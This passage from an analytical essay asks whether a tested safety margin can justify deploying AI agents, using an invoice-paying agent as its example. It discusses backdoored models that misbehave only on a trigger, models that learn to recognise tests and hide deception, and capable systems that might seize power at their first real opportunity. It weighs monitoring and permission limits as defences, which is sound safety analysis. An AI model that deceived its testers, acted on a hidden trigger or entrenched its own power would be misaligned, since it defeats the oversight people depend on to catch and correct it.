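Still, Compton's limit was above zero. A rule against any chance of catastrophe would forbid every option, including the ones the critics prefer. MIRI's engineer expects, very roughly, that an international ban on superintelligence would make extinction ten to a hundred times less likely, and that a huge investment in alignment research would reduce the risk about tenfold again, but does not believe that this would meet Compton's standard. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, writes that he would accept a powerful system with a less than 50 percent chance of killing over a billion people if it carried out some pivotal task. These writers object to the size of the risk, or to the lack of grounds for thinking it small, not to its being above zero.

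Not deploying carries risks too. If the company doesn't use its invoice agent, its clerks will go on making mistakes. But the risk of not acting may be very small. For example, physicists could have avoided any danger from the colliders by leaving them switched off. One participant in the same forum discussion argues that holding back achieves nothing, because developers who slow down for safety will lose to others who don't. That argument would justify deployment with any margin, or with none, so it can't help decide whether a particular t is high enough. It would also be much weaker if the developers agreed to hold back together.

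### Failures that wait for a cue

An agent may keep its rules under any amount of pressure and break them when it sees a particular cue. Let c be the share of sessions that contain the cue, q the chance that the agent fails when it appears, and P₀ the failure rate in all other sessions. The overall rate is

$$P_f=c\,q+(1-c)\,P_0$$

A larger margin can lower P₀, but it does not change c or q. If the cue appears in one session in 50,000 and always causes a failure, the company can expect 20 such failures in a million sessions, whether its margin is 2 or 2,000.

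More testing may still find an ordinary cue, such as an unusual phrase in a supplier's message. A test of 7,400 sessions copied from real ones would have about a 14 percent chance of including it, and a larger test would have a better chance. But the agent might respond to something that no test contains, such as proof that real money has moved. Copying more sessions would never reveal that cue. The bound that needs no curve also fails, because it assumes the trials reproduce everything in real use that affects the agent's behavior.

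*Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* has a similar category for structures that fail in a way nobody designed against. For example, designers once overlooked that a beam can twist sideways as it bends. Calculating bending strength alone would not have revealed this.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a model's response to a cue can survive safety training. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues planted a "backdoor" in language models that made the models misbehave only when the prompt contained a specific trigger. Standard safety training did not reliably remove it. The experiment doesn't show how often such behaviour would arise if nobody had planted it.

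For a very capable system, the cue could be a real opportunity. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a February 2026 forum post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that AGI systems (AI that could do the work of the most able people) will at some point get their first chance to entrench their own power irreversibly, and will have to behave well that first time. He writes that if someone fears a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, it doesn't help to test one with a tenth of the yield and then one with a fifth.

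Engineers establish a margin by testing a structure beyond the load it will carry in service. A team can do this for the invoice agent by simulating a worse quarter than any the company will have. But a safe test can only imitate an opportunity to seize power. The system would face its greatest temptation in use, so its margin for that temptation would be below one.

MIRI's engineer calls a failure hidden if nobody would notice it in normal operation, like a flat spare tyre or a rarely used valve that has stuck open. The engineer worries most that training can produce such failures. If developers catch a model deceiving them in a test and train it until it passes, it may become honest or just better at recognising tests and concealing deception, and developers can't tell which from the higher pass rate.

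The most useful reply is to look for evidence outside pressure tests. For example, researchers can examine a model's internal activity for patterns linked to dishonesty without knowing which cue would trigger it. Dung and Mai judge that this method fails in different ways from the usual training techniques, so it is valuable as a second source of evidence. But it may miss behaviour that has no stable internal pattern, and a model trained to lose the pattern might learn to deceive more effectively. Records of the training data could show whether someone had planted a trigger, though probably not whether the model had formed one by itself.

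A company can also reduce q, or the harm that follows, without knowing the cue. If the invoice agent has no power to send payments, no cue can make it send one. Monitoring will reveal a cue after the first visible failure, which is soon enough if the failure is a $10,000 payment but not if it is an irreversible loss of control.

### Can AI developers work like engineers?

Byrnes wrote his post partly in reply to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had argued in 2021 that AI developers would succeed if they adopted the safety practices of other engineering professions. A year later, Achiam called for detailed specifications of how AI systems should behave, perhaps hundreds of pages long, with acceptable error tolerances.

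Byrnes had worked at a firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and equipment for a spacecraft that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. He says such work requires engineers to know exactly what the device must do and in what conditions, and to understand it well enough to predict its performance from the properties of its parts. They use these predictions to work out what margins, spare components and inspections it needs. They also compare many test measurements with the predictions, so a test can reveal a gap in their understanding even if the device passes. The spacecraft equipment worked the first time, although nobody could try it out in the sun's atmosphere beforehand.

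By this standard, passing a pressure test is weak evidence, because AI developers have no theory to compare the result with. Byrnes concludes that high-reliability engineering doesn't transfer to AGI today, because nobody can specify what a system that founds and runs its own company should do each day. He also thinks developers will have to find some equivalent, since he knows of no other way to make a new system work the first time in a new situation.

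Several people who replied to Byrnes were more hopeful about specifications. One noted that AI companies already write long ones for their current models. Another recommended the methods of Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety, in which engineers specify the outcomes they want to prevent and the conditions that make those outcomes possible. Byrnes had already considered a similar proposal, a list of prohibitions such as the law. He argues that a clever system would find loopholes in any such list, and that nobody knows how to make it reliably follow the intent behind the rules. His objection is much weaker for the invoice agent, because its main prohibition fits in one sentence and violations appear in the bank's records.

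Another participant suggested aiming for high reliability on narrow tasks, such as 99.99 percent success against certain kinds of attack. Byrnes compares this to a car that is 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but may be useless at high speed in cold rain. He distinguishes this reliability from robustness, the ability to cope when conditions change. A pressure margin measures robustness only to changes in pressure. An agent that withstands three times the usual pressure may still fail when the company gives it a new tool.

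One commenter argued that if 99.9 percent of the AI systems in a data centre are aligned, they could check the others, much as institutions manage with unreliable people. This works poorly if the systems are copies that fail together. Another proposal was to confine the most capable systems to tightly controlled settings, such as producing mathematical proofs that people can verify. That would make a finite margin easier to defend, but would sacrifice much of the economic value that Byrnes expects developers to pursue. An engineer of large cloud systems added that beyond about 99.9 percent reliability, each improvement costs far more than the last, partly because developers have to leave out features too complex to verify.

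### Alone, with conditions, or never

The objections about gross errors and cues show that a finite margin is not enough by itself. Passing at t can't show that the company will deploy the version it tested, or that the tests contained every relevant cue. Doubt about the calculation is a weaker objection, because it matters only when the target is close to the floor or below it. If the company could tolerate one failure in 100 sessions, a floor of one in 1,000 would not matter.

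The claim that a margin suffices under stated conditions is easier to defend. Suppose the tests support a failure rate of one in 1,000 sessions, doubt about the model adds another one in 1,000, and the bank's software independently stops 99 out of 100 unsigned payments. One session in 50,000 then ends in an unsigned payment. If the bank also limits each payment to $10,000, the expected loss is 20 cents a session, which may well be less than the agent saves. If the model is wrong and nobody notices, a million sessions could cost $10 million. The loss should be far smaller if staff check the accounts daily and stop the agent at the first unsigned payment. The justification therefore depends on the payment limit, the independence of the software and the daily checks as much as on t. Unlimited harm and hidden opportunities count against this claim only where a company can't meet such conditions,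 as with a system that could do irreversible damage before anyone stopped it.

Ord and colleagues accept that some remaining doubt can be tolerable if it is small enough for the stakes, so their argument alone doesn't show that a margin is never sufficient. Those who claim this have to show that the possible harm is too great to accept even the smallest doubt that independent evidence could leave, or that no available evidence can exclude a dangerous cue. Byrnes and MIRI's engineer make a serious case for this about future superhuman systems, but their reasons don't extend to every program that handles invoices. Even for the systems they fear, pressure tests can provide evidence against deployment. If an agent sends an unsigned payment at a pressure of 15, the team has a good reason to deny it access to the bank account, however it might behave at 30.
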